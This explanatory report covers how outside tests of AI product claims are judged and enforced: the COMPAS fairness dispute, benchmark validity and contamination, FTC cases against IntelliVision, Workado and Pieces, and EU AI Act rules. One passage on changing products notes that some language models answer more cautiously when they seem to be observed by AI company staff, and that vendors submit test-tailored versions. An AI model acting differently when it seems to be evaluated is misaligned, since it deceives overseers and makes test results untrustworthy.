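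Mistakes in the answer key can also make a test result less trustworthy. If 1 percent of the labels in the 200-text test are wrong, a detector that is 98 percent accurate would seem to make about six errors instead of four, and the chance of its showing ten or more would rise from 0.7 to about 7.5 percent. Because a few wrong labels can make a convincing refutation doubtful, a tester who disputes a very high accuracy figure should have a second person check every apparent error.

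### The COMPAS dispute

A large test can still mislead if the tester and the vendor measure different things. The best-known example concerns COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, made by Northpointe (now equivant). In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later arrests. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the main comparison covered 7,214 people and counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would be arrested for a new crime within two years.

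| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: not arrested again, but scored 5 or more | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: arrested again, but scored 4 or less | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: scored 5 or more, and arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher score. Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows that a higher score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups, so a judge could read the score the same way for everyone. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias. ProPublica accepted that about 60 percent of higher-scored defendants in each group had reoffended,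 but said the disparity was in the errors.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two results are connected. The four rows of the table must satisfy this equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate. The equation follows from counting people, as an invented example shows. It has two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3.

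| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled high risk (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone labelled high risk, if 60% of them reoffend | 583 | 350 |
| Labelled high risk, but do not reoffend | 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

The same share of high-risk labels is wrong in both groups, and the software misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labeled high risk in the group with the higher base rate. That group has more reoffenders, so the software labels more people high risk. Since the share of wrong labels is fixed, it wrongly labels more people, out of a smaller number who will not reoffend.

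Setting different thresholds for the two groups could equalise the error rates, but the "high risk" label would then mean something different in each group. If both groups had false positive and false negative rates of 30 percent, 70 percent of the people labelled high risk would reoffend in one group and only 50 percent in the other. When base rates differ, no tool that makes mistakes can equalise the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. If a seller promises "no bias" without saying which measure it means, someone can therefore always show that the promise is broken.

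*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends this result, proving that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. It also finds that approximate fairness is possible, but that keeping the same predictive power requires giving up more fairness as base rates move apart.

The equation does not justify every gap, though, because a more accurate tool would have a smaller one. If the PPV in the example rose to 0.9 and the FNR fell to 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10 and 4 percent, and the gap would shrink from 27 percentage points to 6. COMPAS was not very accurate. In ProPublica's test, when one of two defendants reoffended sooner, COMPAS put that defendant in the higher risk category 63.6 percent of the time. Northpointe's own study had reported 68 percent, still below the 70 percent that the company said usually indicates satisfactory accuracy.

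Which measure should count depends on what happens to the people who get the label, so the equation alone can't settle it. Chouldechova considers a court that gives longer sentences to anyone labelled high risk. If the label added 10 months, then at the false positive rates ProPublica found, defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 4.5 extra months if they were Black and 2.3 if they were white. If the label led to help instead, such as drug treatment, false positives would do less harm, and the high false negative rate among white defendants would matter more.

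*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of ProPublica and Northpointe that "both were right". That is a fair description of their numbers, but both drew conclusions that went further than the numbers did. A careful reader would use the numbers and accept neither conclusion, because a result on one measure of bias cannot settle whether a product is biased in every sense.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

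Both sides counted a new arrest as reoffending, which is the outcome the score predicts according to Northpointe's guide. But an arrest is an imperfect record of a crime. If officers in Broward County arrested Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates came from policing. No calculation with those records could reveal this, because it would use the arrests themselves to determine who reoffended.

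Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces the problem to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? It separates what can be measured directly, such as how often a program adds numbers correctly, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. A high score in arithmetic is good evidence that a program can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected set of difficult science questions. A good score shows that a model can answer such questions, but companies have used results like this to advertise "graduate-level reasoning", a much broader ability.

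The same questions apply to ordinary products. Suppose a vendor claims that the detector in the earlier example identifies AI writing, and it scored 98 percent on essays written either entirely by a student or entirely by a chatbot. Many students write their own essays and ask a chatbot to correct the grammar, but the test included no such essays. A school would have to decide whether such an essay counts as AI writing before anyone could say whether the tool classified it correctly. An outside tester who includes a hundred of these essays and counts every flag as an error has made that decision for the school, and should say so.

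Researchers who build benchmarks often skip these steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78 percent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, and only 53 percent included any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of the published rankings could not tell whether a difference was real or due to chance.

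The review does not cover benchmarks that companies publish on their own, or anything since 2024. Its 29 reviewers also had to make many judgement calls, and when two of them read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the reviewers would have to be badly wrong for the overall picture to look good.

Bean and colleagues describe how a test can measure something other than what it is meant to measure. One common benchmark uses problems from a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so the numbers are easy to work with by hand. A model's score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a set format, such as a particular computer notation, and a model that knew the answer could lose marks for the format. Product tests have the same problem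 when, for example, a tester scores a medical chatbot by looking for one exact phrase and marks down correct answers that are worded differently.

*New Report* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Generalized accuracy is less certain because the benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when nobody can say which would do better on new questions of the same type. Vendors nearly always advertise benchmark accuracy, but customers need generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and a statistician cannot tell from the scores whether a hospital's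 patients or a school's essays are similar enough.

One way to judge whether a test result can be trusted is to compare it with the results of other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions from psychology. Results from tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and results from tests of different abilities should not agree so closely that the tests seem to measure the same thing. If one study ranks three legal research tools by how often they invent cases, and another study with different questions ranks them in the opposite order, at least one of the studies is measuring something besides how often the tools invent cases. The best evidence is still a record of how a product performed in use, like the one the hospitals made for Epic's sepsis model.

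### A product that changes

A test result applies only to the version tested. A vendor can respond to criticism, as Amazon did, by saying that the tester used an old version. But favourable results go out of date just as quickly, so a vendor cannot fairly dismiss an outside test for this reason while advertising a score from an equally old version.

Showing that an update helped requires testing both the old and new versions, on more cases than people expect. If an error rate falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, a tester needs about 900 cases for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. With 200 cases each, the expected result is 10 errors before and 5 after, a difference that luck could easily produce. Running both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because differences between the cases cancel out. But reusing a test is risky if its questions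 have become public.

Public test questions tend to end up in the text used to train language models, so a high score may reflect memory. Bean and colleagues note that this contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They cite GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. Models scored significantly lower on new problems of the same kind that researchers wrote. Developers can also fit a product to a benchmark without seeing the answers by trying many changes and keeping those that raise the score.

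Some companies go further and submit a version made for the test, as Meta did with a variant of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. Carmakers have sold vehicles that cut their emissions only during official tests, and some language models answer more cautiously when they seem to be talking to an AI company's staff, although the effects were small on average in the research described by Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

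Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, avoids special treatment by buying what it tests at retail prices. Hand, who works there, writes in *Test AI, Against What?* that it spends more than $30 million a year on purchases and refuses free samples. One car dealer said he would have treated the buyer differently if he had known the car was going to Consumer Reports. To test financial apps, the organisation opens accounts and moves small amounts of money through them, and nobody at the app's company knows which accounts are being used for testing. Testers therefore get the same version as customers, but they may have to pretend to be ordinary users, which some vendors' terms forbid.

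### Mistakes and interests of testers

Outside testers make mistakes that favour nobody in particular. ProPublica published its COMPAS data, and many researchers used the file to study fairness. Three years later, the economist Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the file included people it should have left out. ProPublica should have excluded everyone scored less than two years before it stopped collecting records, but it excluded only those who had not been arrested again and kept the 998 who had. As a result, the file had 40 percent too many reoffenders, and the two-year reoffending rate appeared to be 45.1 percent instead of 36.2 percent.

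The mistake barely affected ProPublica's main finding. The false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had handled those correctly. The false negative rate hardly changed. But the mistake made COMPAS look better on the measure Northpointe preferred, the share of higher-scored defendants who reoffended. If we put the corrected base rate into Chouldechova's equation and keep the two error rates the same, that share drops from 61 to about 52 percent.

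The extra reoffenders in ProPublica's two-year file also affect research that used it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) used the file and found a statistically significant difference between Black and white defendants in positive predictive value, which would mean that COMPAS did not quite meet even Northpointe's standard. But the extra reoffenders distort positive predictive value, so someone would have to repeat the analysis on corrected data before giving the difference much weight.

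ProPublica made a smaller mistake in its technical reply to Northpointe. It wrote that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but its own table shows that 59 percent of higher-scored white defendants reoffended, compared with 63 percent of higher-scored Black defendants. ProPublica based its statement on a likelihood ratio, which compares how often higher scores go to people who reoffend and to people who do not. The ratio leaves out each group's base rate of reoffending, so it cannot show on its own which group's higher-scored members will reoffend more often.

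Because vendors know how their product works, they can find errors that outsiders miss. A 2018 study in *Science Advances* described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. The vendor, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these inputs identified defendants' needs and had nothing to do with the risk score.

A product can also produce poor results because the tester used it poorly. Language models can give different answers when a question is reworded slightly, so results from a single phrasing depend partly on that phrasing. If a tester gives a legal research tool vague questions with no jurisdiction or date, the vendor can fairly object that a lawyer would have supplied them. But not all customers follow the manual, so the most useful test reports results for both a careful user and an ordinary one, and buyers can decide which resembles their staff.

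Testers' interests can affect which results reach the public. Suppose a detector is 98 percent accurate, and 20 people independently test it on 40 texts each. There is a 61 percent chance that at least one of them will find three or more errors, which looks like good evidence against the claim. If that person publishes and the other 19 do not, readers will see only a failed test of a product that meets its claim. This can happen without anyone cheating, because journalists and academic journals prefer surprising results. Readers are misled in the vendor's favor when it commissions several tests and publishes only the best result. A single tester can also mislead readers by checking 20 groups and reporting only the one with the worst score.

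Money can influence a test without deciding its result. An evaluation company may hope for the vendor's business, a campaign group may need donors who dislike the product, and a rival wants the vendor's customers. Academics depend on outside funding too. The acknowledgements in *Measuring what Matters* list a Meta grant for research on evaluating language models, alongside support from public bodies and charities. The grant is no reason to reject the review, which criticises the whole field, but readers can take it into account only because the authors disclosed it. Whether a biased tester's result is sound depends on whether someone with a different interest can repeat it.

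### How to make a result more reliable

Testers can prevent many disputes by recording the product's version number (if the vendor provides one), the test dates, the settings and every answer the product gave. Others can then re-mark the saved answers under a different definition of an error, even after the vendor has withdrawn the product. A vendor that wants a fair retest can help by keeping the old version available for a while.

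Publishing the test plan before the test begins makes selective reporting harder. The plan should specify how many cases the tester will use, which groups it will compare, what counts as an error and what result would count against the claim. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026 for developers, buyers and outside evaluators, similarly starts with defining the objective. In the COMPAS case, when Northpointe objected to ProPublica treating medium scores as a warning, ProPublica could cite the company's own manual and a second analysis it had already run. When it counted only high scores, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to get the high-risk label. A tester with a plan can still look for other patterns, as long as the report separates what the tester set out to check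 from what it found along the way.

Hidden test data reduces contamination. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data in an environment that NIST controls, starting with image analysis tasks (NIST, 2026). However, outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes or bad labels, so they must trust whoever wrote them. A tester can limit this problem by publishing a sample of the questions and releasing the rest when it replaces them. Secrecy is less necessary where computers can generate endless new questions of the same kind, as in arithmetic.

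Giving the vendor a few weeks to reply before publication would catch errors like the one equivant complained about. The vendor should be able to correct facts and have its objections printed, but not to delay the study indefinitely or veto it. Some objections will be correct but make no difference. Northpointe noticed that ProPublica had entered overlapping dates for some defendants in one analysis, and ProPublica admitted the error, which affected 4 of 10,985 people. Advance notice also gives the vendor time to fix the product before the report comes out. That benefits customers, but the report then has to make clear that it describes the earlier version.

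Replication is the strongest check, and it requires testers to share their data and methods. NTIA recommends methods that others can repeat, but warns that trade secrets may make this difficult. Barenstein could find ProPublica's mistake only because the journalists had published their files, so a tester whose published work contains an error may deserve more trust than one who publishes nothing. A second test can also give a different result without the first being wrong. Differences between hospitals and their patients may partly explain why the sepsis model's results varied so much from one hospital to another.

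Replication also helps with small groups. The tester in the first example could conclude very little from two errors in 40 texts from second-language students. If four more testers each got the same result with 40 new texts, there would be 10 errors in 200, and the claim would fail for those students as clearly as it did for the whole sample. The testers would have to use the same version and the same definition of an error, and anyone who found no errors would have to publish too.

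## When does an unsupported claim bring legal consequences?

A vendor can ignore an outside test, however sound, unless someone with legal power acts on it. In the United States, that is usually the FTC or a state attorney general, and they rely on law much older than AI.

### The reasonable-basis rule

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to identify a particular customer who was misled, as Free Press (2026), a media policy group, notes in a comment to the agency.

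A factual claim about a product implies that the seller has evidence for it, so the seller needs a reasonable basis before making the claim. The FTC adopted this rule in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment and restated it in 1984. If an advertisement says "tests prove" something, the seller must have those tests. Otherwise, the evidence the seller needs depends on the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would want.

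A vendor that advertises 98 percent accuracy without having tested its product breaks the law, even if later testing confirms the figure. A competitor suing over the same advertisement would usually have to prove the figure false.

The FTC also doesn't have to weigh a deceptive claim's harm against its benefits, as the law firm Spencer Fane explains in *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). Under Section 5's separate ban on unfair practices, the agency must show substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. It can win a deception case without proving that the product's design hurt anyone. An outside test gives the agency a reason to ask what evidence the vendor had for its claim.

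### NIST's test of face recognition

For face recognition, the US government publishes such tests itself. NIST has run a continuous test since 2017, which any developer can enter for free. The developer submits software that NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developer never sees, such as visa pictures and police mugshots, and publishes the results under the developer's name.

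In the basic test, the software scores the similarity of two photographs, and anything at or above a threshold T counts as a match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports two error rates:

FMR(T) = pairs of different people scoring T or more / all pairs of different people

FNMR(T) = pairs of the same person scoring below T / all pairs of the same person

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) and raises the false non-match rate (FNMR). Suppose one product misses 0.1 percent of true matches and accepts one stranger in 1,000, while another misses 1 percent and accepts one stranger in a million. Nobody can tell from those figures which is more accurate, because the second product may use a stricter threshold. NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold to give the same false match rate, such as one in a million, and compares the false non-match rates. To look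 for bias, it can keep the threshold fixed and calculate the error rates for each group.

Developers can keep submitting new versions, so the results also show change over time. In a talk with data up to 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother charted one company's submissions since 2017, those of Rank One Computing, and found broad and lasting gains. He also warned about the risk of continuing to use old algorithms.

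The test is voluntary, so a vendor that expects a bad result can stay out. Amazon did not submit Rekognition for NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences. The algorithm a vendor submits may also differ from the one in its product, and NIST's test photographs may be better or worse than a customer's. NIST says that naming a product does not mean it endorses the product or considers it the best available. Still, the results are public and cover many rivals under the same conditions, and NIST does not sell a competing product.

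### IntelliVision

IntelliVision's software was used in a home security system and a smart-home control panel, where a false match could give a stranger access and a false non-match could lock out the owner. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp., Complaint*, the company advertised the software as free of racial bias from late 2018 to early 2024.

During that time, IntelliVision submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. NIST's tests showed that their error rates differed by people's sex and region of birth. As of 19 December 2023, the company's algorithms were not among the best 100 for false non-match rate. IntelliVision had chosen to enter the tests, so it could hardly call them unfamiliar or unfair. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* notes that the problem was that NIST's results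 did not support the company's claims, not that testing was lacking.

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's claims about its accuracy ranking and the millions of faces it trained on were false or misleading. It alleged that the company's claims about bias were either false or misleading, or made without evidence to support them. The agency could bring the case without settling what "bias" means because it alleged that IntelliVision had no testing to support those claims.

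The FTC expects firms to have evidence for every reasonable meaning of an advertisement, and Ferguson cites its 1984 defense of this position. The agency accepted that firms are unlikely to have evidence for meanings they did not intend, but said they should generally know how a reasonable customer would read their words. It also promised to challenge only reasonable readings.

The FTC's settlement, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp., Decision and Order*, forbids the company to make claims about accuracy or lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing". Qualified people must conduct and evaluate the testing objectively, using a method that experts generally accept as giving accurate and reliable results. The company must record the dates, methods and results of the testing, along with anything that contradicts the results. It must also record the number and source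 of the images, how many different people they show, how it altered them, and any information it collected on demographics and skin tone. Those records would reveal whether the company had padded a test set with variants of the same faces, which is how the FTC says it built up its training data.

The order does not set a maximum error rate, define bias or require an outside tester. IntelliVision can sell an inaccurate product as long as it does not misrepresent the product's accuracy. It paid nothing and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order lasts 20 years, and the FTC says each breach could bring a penalty of up to $51,744. FTC staff may pose as customers to check compliance. The agency approved the final order in January 2025 after receiving no public comments.

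### Workado

The evidence against Workado was public too, but it came from the people who built the model. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Complaint*, students in Norway made the model behind Workado's AI-text detector for an undergraduate thesis and published it online with their test results. Workado did not create, train or tune it. The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold access to the detector for $49 a month, mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing.

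The students had tested the model on several kinds of text. Their results included the following.

| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human-written and AI-written non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model caught | 53.2% |

Workado advertised the first figure for all kinds of text but did not itself test the product on the kind its customers submitted. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said independent testing had found the product only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content.

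The FTC accused the company of using the wrong number, but made a similar mistake in that announcement by mixing up two measures. The 53 percent figure is the share of AI-written texts the model caught, and leaves out how it did on human writing. If the last two figures in the table come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model got about 96 percent of the human texts right (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), while a coin toss would get half of them right. The FTC was more careful in the complaint, where it made the coin-toss comparison for users who want to know whether a detector would catch their AI-written copy. The comparison is fair for those users. The 98 percent claim was badly wrong for everyday text on either measure, so the FTC's mistake does not weaken its case.

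The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, prohibits Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of any product it sells for detecting AI-made text or images unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The evidence must be good, plentiful and recent enough by the standards of the field. Workado must also consider it alongside all other relevant evidence, which should prevent the company from choosing its best result and ignoring the rest, as the FTC says it did.

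Workado must keep its test data, its reasons for thinking that the data suits the expected uses, records of how it kept training and test data apart, and its counts of right and wrong answers in each class. An outsider who could read these records could check for most of the faults that make a benchmark misleading, but the order requires Workado only to keep them for the FTC, not to publish them. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had described a further duty to post a summary of the evidence for each claim on the product's web page. The final order omits this duty, though one of its clauses still refers to a provision on public statements.

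EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to require Workado to submit its detector for third-party testing. The FTC declined, saying that the evidence for a claim may include independent testing but that the existing terms were enough. The vendor can therefore still check its own claims. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* notes that the standard for reliable evidence about AI performance is still developing, so lawyers don't yet know exactly what will satisfy the agency.

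The order required Workado to email its subscribers about the settlement but did not provide refunds. Using the required wording, Workado told them that it had stopped making the 98 percent claim and hoped they would use the tool as a guide to improve their writing.

### Pieces Technologies

State attorneys general enforce similar laws. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software uses generative AI to write hospital notes. The company had advertised "critical" and "severe" hallucination rates of less than 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, called the figures "likely inaccurate", according to Healthcare Dive.

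Texas did not announce its own figure for the company's hallucination rate. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated the rate accurately. A hospital could not tell from their statements who was right. As shown earlier, supporting such a low rate would take about 300,000 cases without an error, and no public test came close to settling whether the rate was accurate. The rate also depended on which mistakes the company counted as severe.

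Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises a measure of its products' output, it must either explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. The explanation helps outsiders even if they never learn the true error rate, because they need to know what counts as an error to repeat a test.

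Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The agreement lasts five years, and Pieces says the attorney general can end it after one year if the company asks.

| | IntelliVision | Workado | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Top accuracy, zero bias | 98% accuracy | Severe errors below 0.001% |
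| Contrary evidence | NIST's public tests | The model developers' published tests | No rival figure announced |
| Penalty paid | None | None | None |
| Length of order or agreement | 20 years | 20 years | 5 years |

### What these laws miss

Enforcement is rare and slow. The FTC announced the IntelliVision case as the second major case over AI face recognition in a year. By then, IntelliVision had been making its claims for about five years. Workado had dropped its main claim and its paid subscription by August 2024, a year before the final order against it. A vendor that advertised an untested figure could reasonably expect to sell its product for years before anyone intervened.

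The penalties are also small. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering customers' money in court. It can still get money in some cases. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000. Most of the threat comes from the penalties for violating an FTC order, which apply only to companies already under one.

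Vague claims are less likely to bring legal consequences than precise ones, because an enforcer can check a table of error rates for each group but has no way to measure "responsible AI." A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a vendor to delete the table, even though customers would lose useful information.

A vendor that makes no claims faces even less legal risk. The companies in *Gender Shades* had made few checkable claims, so substantiation law would have given the FTC little basis for action against them, despite their high error rates for darker-skinned women. However, leaving out an important fact can make a company's other statements misleading. If Workado had sold its tool for checking blog posts without giving any accuracy figure, the FTC could still have objected that the company hid the tool's training on academic text, though that case would have been harder to win.

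The ban on unfair practices can apply to companies that made no claim. The FTC used it against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, alleging that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to protect shoppers from errors in its face recognition. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years, a much heavier consequence than any of the three vendors faced. However, the FTC had to make a case about harm to customers, and Rite Aid was a user of the software, not its maker.

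### The Rytr reversal

Since 2025 the FTC has become more reluctant to pursue AI companies for what their products might do. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of giving customers the means to deceive others. The tool could turn a short prompt into a detailed product review containing facts the user had not supplied. The FTC did not accuse Rytr of overstating what the tool could do. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, voted against the case. The final order barred Rytr from selling review-generating services.

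BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, called on the FTC to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December the FTC, with Ferguson as chairman, set aside the Rytr order, saying that the complaint had not met the law's requirements and that the order burdened innovation.

The FTC continued to target false claims about performance. The two commissioners then in office had both voted for the Workado order four months earlier. In July 2026 the FTC repeated the principle in a proposed policy statement. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the statement does not treat producing hallucinations as deceptive in itself, but misstating how often they occur may be. A company in Pieces's position could therefore still face a federal case.

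### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

Most of that proposal, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applies deception law to the way companies shape their models' answers. An executive order of December 2025 had told the agency to explain how the law treats state requirements to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

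According to a passage that Sayyed (2026) quotes in a critical comment, AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems are meant to give the best answers that technology and resources allow. Consumers therefore expect answers undistorted by undisclosed objectives. A company that steers its system towards another goal without telling them may be deceiving them, even if it does so to obey a state law. The FTC points to Colorado's AI law, which it says appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to serve the state's ideological objectives. The FTC argues that federal regulation implicitly overrides such a law wherever the two conflict.

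Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the proposal as extending deception law from what companies say about a product to how they design and optimise it. In the IntelliVision case, the company had used the word "bias", and the FTC asked what a reasonable customer would take it to mean. Under the proposal, the FTC itself decides what the company has promised. Sayyed objects that when an implied claim is not evident from a company's own words, the FTC's policy on deception requires outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers inferred it. Keith Fentonmiller similarly objects in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the proposal identifies no false advertisement and no deceived consumer.

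Other critics object on free-speech grounds. The ACLU (2026) argues that deciding what a model should say can be an editorial choice, and cites OpenAI's published instructions for ChatGPT to avoid gore and to rely on evidence for factual answers. In a joint comment with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, EFF (2026), a digital rights group, says the proposal would make the FTC the judge of which outputs are accurate enough. EFF also says that the agency cannot override state laws Congress has left in place, and that the vague wording would let officials improperly pressure developers.

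Ferguson defends the proposal as an answer to "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, agrees that laws like Colorado's threaten free speech, but it also warns against restrictions from the FTC and prefers to address worries about accuracy through education.

The claim about Colorado has another weakness. If the deception lies in hiding the objective, a company could obey both laws by telling users what it changed and why. EFF argues that such disclaimers would worsen the speech problem, but if they are enough to avoid deception, the conflict between state and federal law largely disappears.

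The proposal's effect on vendors who worry about bias would depend on how they reduce it. Better training data, like Microsoft's for its gender classifier, can make a product both fairer and more accurate, which would hardly count as suppressing accuracy. But a vendor that set different thresholds for two groups to equalise their false positive rates could lose some accuracy, and might face a charge of deception under the proposal if it kept the change secret. If it left the thresholds alone and advertised "no bias", it could face the same charge IntelliVision did. It could reduce both risks by publishing its error rates for each group and explaining its choice of threshold.

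Outside tests would also be less useful for enforcing this theory than for checking an accuracy figure. A tester can show that a system treats two groups differently or gives a wrong answer, but black-box tests seldom reveal why. The FTC would usually need internal documents or testimony to prove that a company had steered its model towards a hidden goal.

The comment period on the FTC's proposed policy statement closed on 31 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists no final version. BCLP describes a policy statement as the least binding form of agency guidance. Even if the FTC adopts this one, it must still prove in each case that a company misled reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them.

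## What do mandated standards and audits require, and have they worked?

Mandated standards and audits require someone to measure a product and record the results even if the vendor makes no claims about it, whereas advertising law does little to constrain a vendor that makes no claims. The European Union has written detailed rules like this for AI, but the ones that matter most for accuracy and bias do not apply until December 2027. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023 but has barely enforced the requirement. The best evidence on whether mandatory audits work therefore comes from older schemes for factories, medical implants and cars.

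### What the EU requires of high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Most of its product rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that may already need outside safety approval, such as medical devices. They also include AI for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometrics, education, employment (such as ranking job applicants), credit scoring, policing and migration.

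The European Commission's online text of *Article 10* of the Act requires vendors to train and test these systems on data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must suit the people and setting the system is meant for. Vendors must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them.

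Checking for racial bias usually requires knowing people's race, which European data protection law treats as sensitive information. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended Act lets vendors use this information to find and correct bias if no other data will do. They must delete it afterwards and may not let other parties see it. That protects the people it describes, but an outside researcher who wants to repeat the vendor's bias test will have to find other labelled data.

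The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy. Police forces and the people they wrongly flag would probably disagree about what level is appropriate, as the British dispute over face search thresholds suggests.

But the vendor must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and explain how that accuracy was measured. A hospital could then check the stated figure against its own patients' records, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis model, and the vendor could not avoid the comparison by withholding the figure.

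The most revealing information goes into the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents, which include:

- where the training data came from, and how the vendor selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom customers will use it;
- the measures used to look for discriminatory effects, and why the chosen performance measures suit the system; and
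- test logs, with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

A file like this would have settled the question of IntelliVision's training data, but the vendor writes it for national authorities and approved assessors, not the public. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can get it through the authority that supervises the market, but researchers and rejected job applicants have no such right. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the file.

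### European standards

The EU relies on technical standards to give engineers the detail that words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" lack. The European Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. It then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, systems that conform to a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that each standard will have an annex matching its clauses to those requirements.

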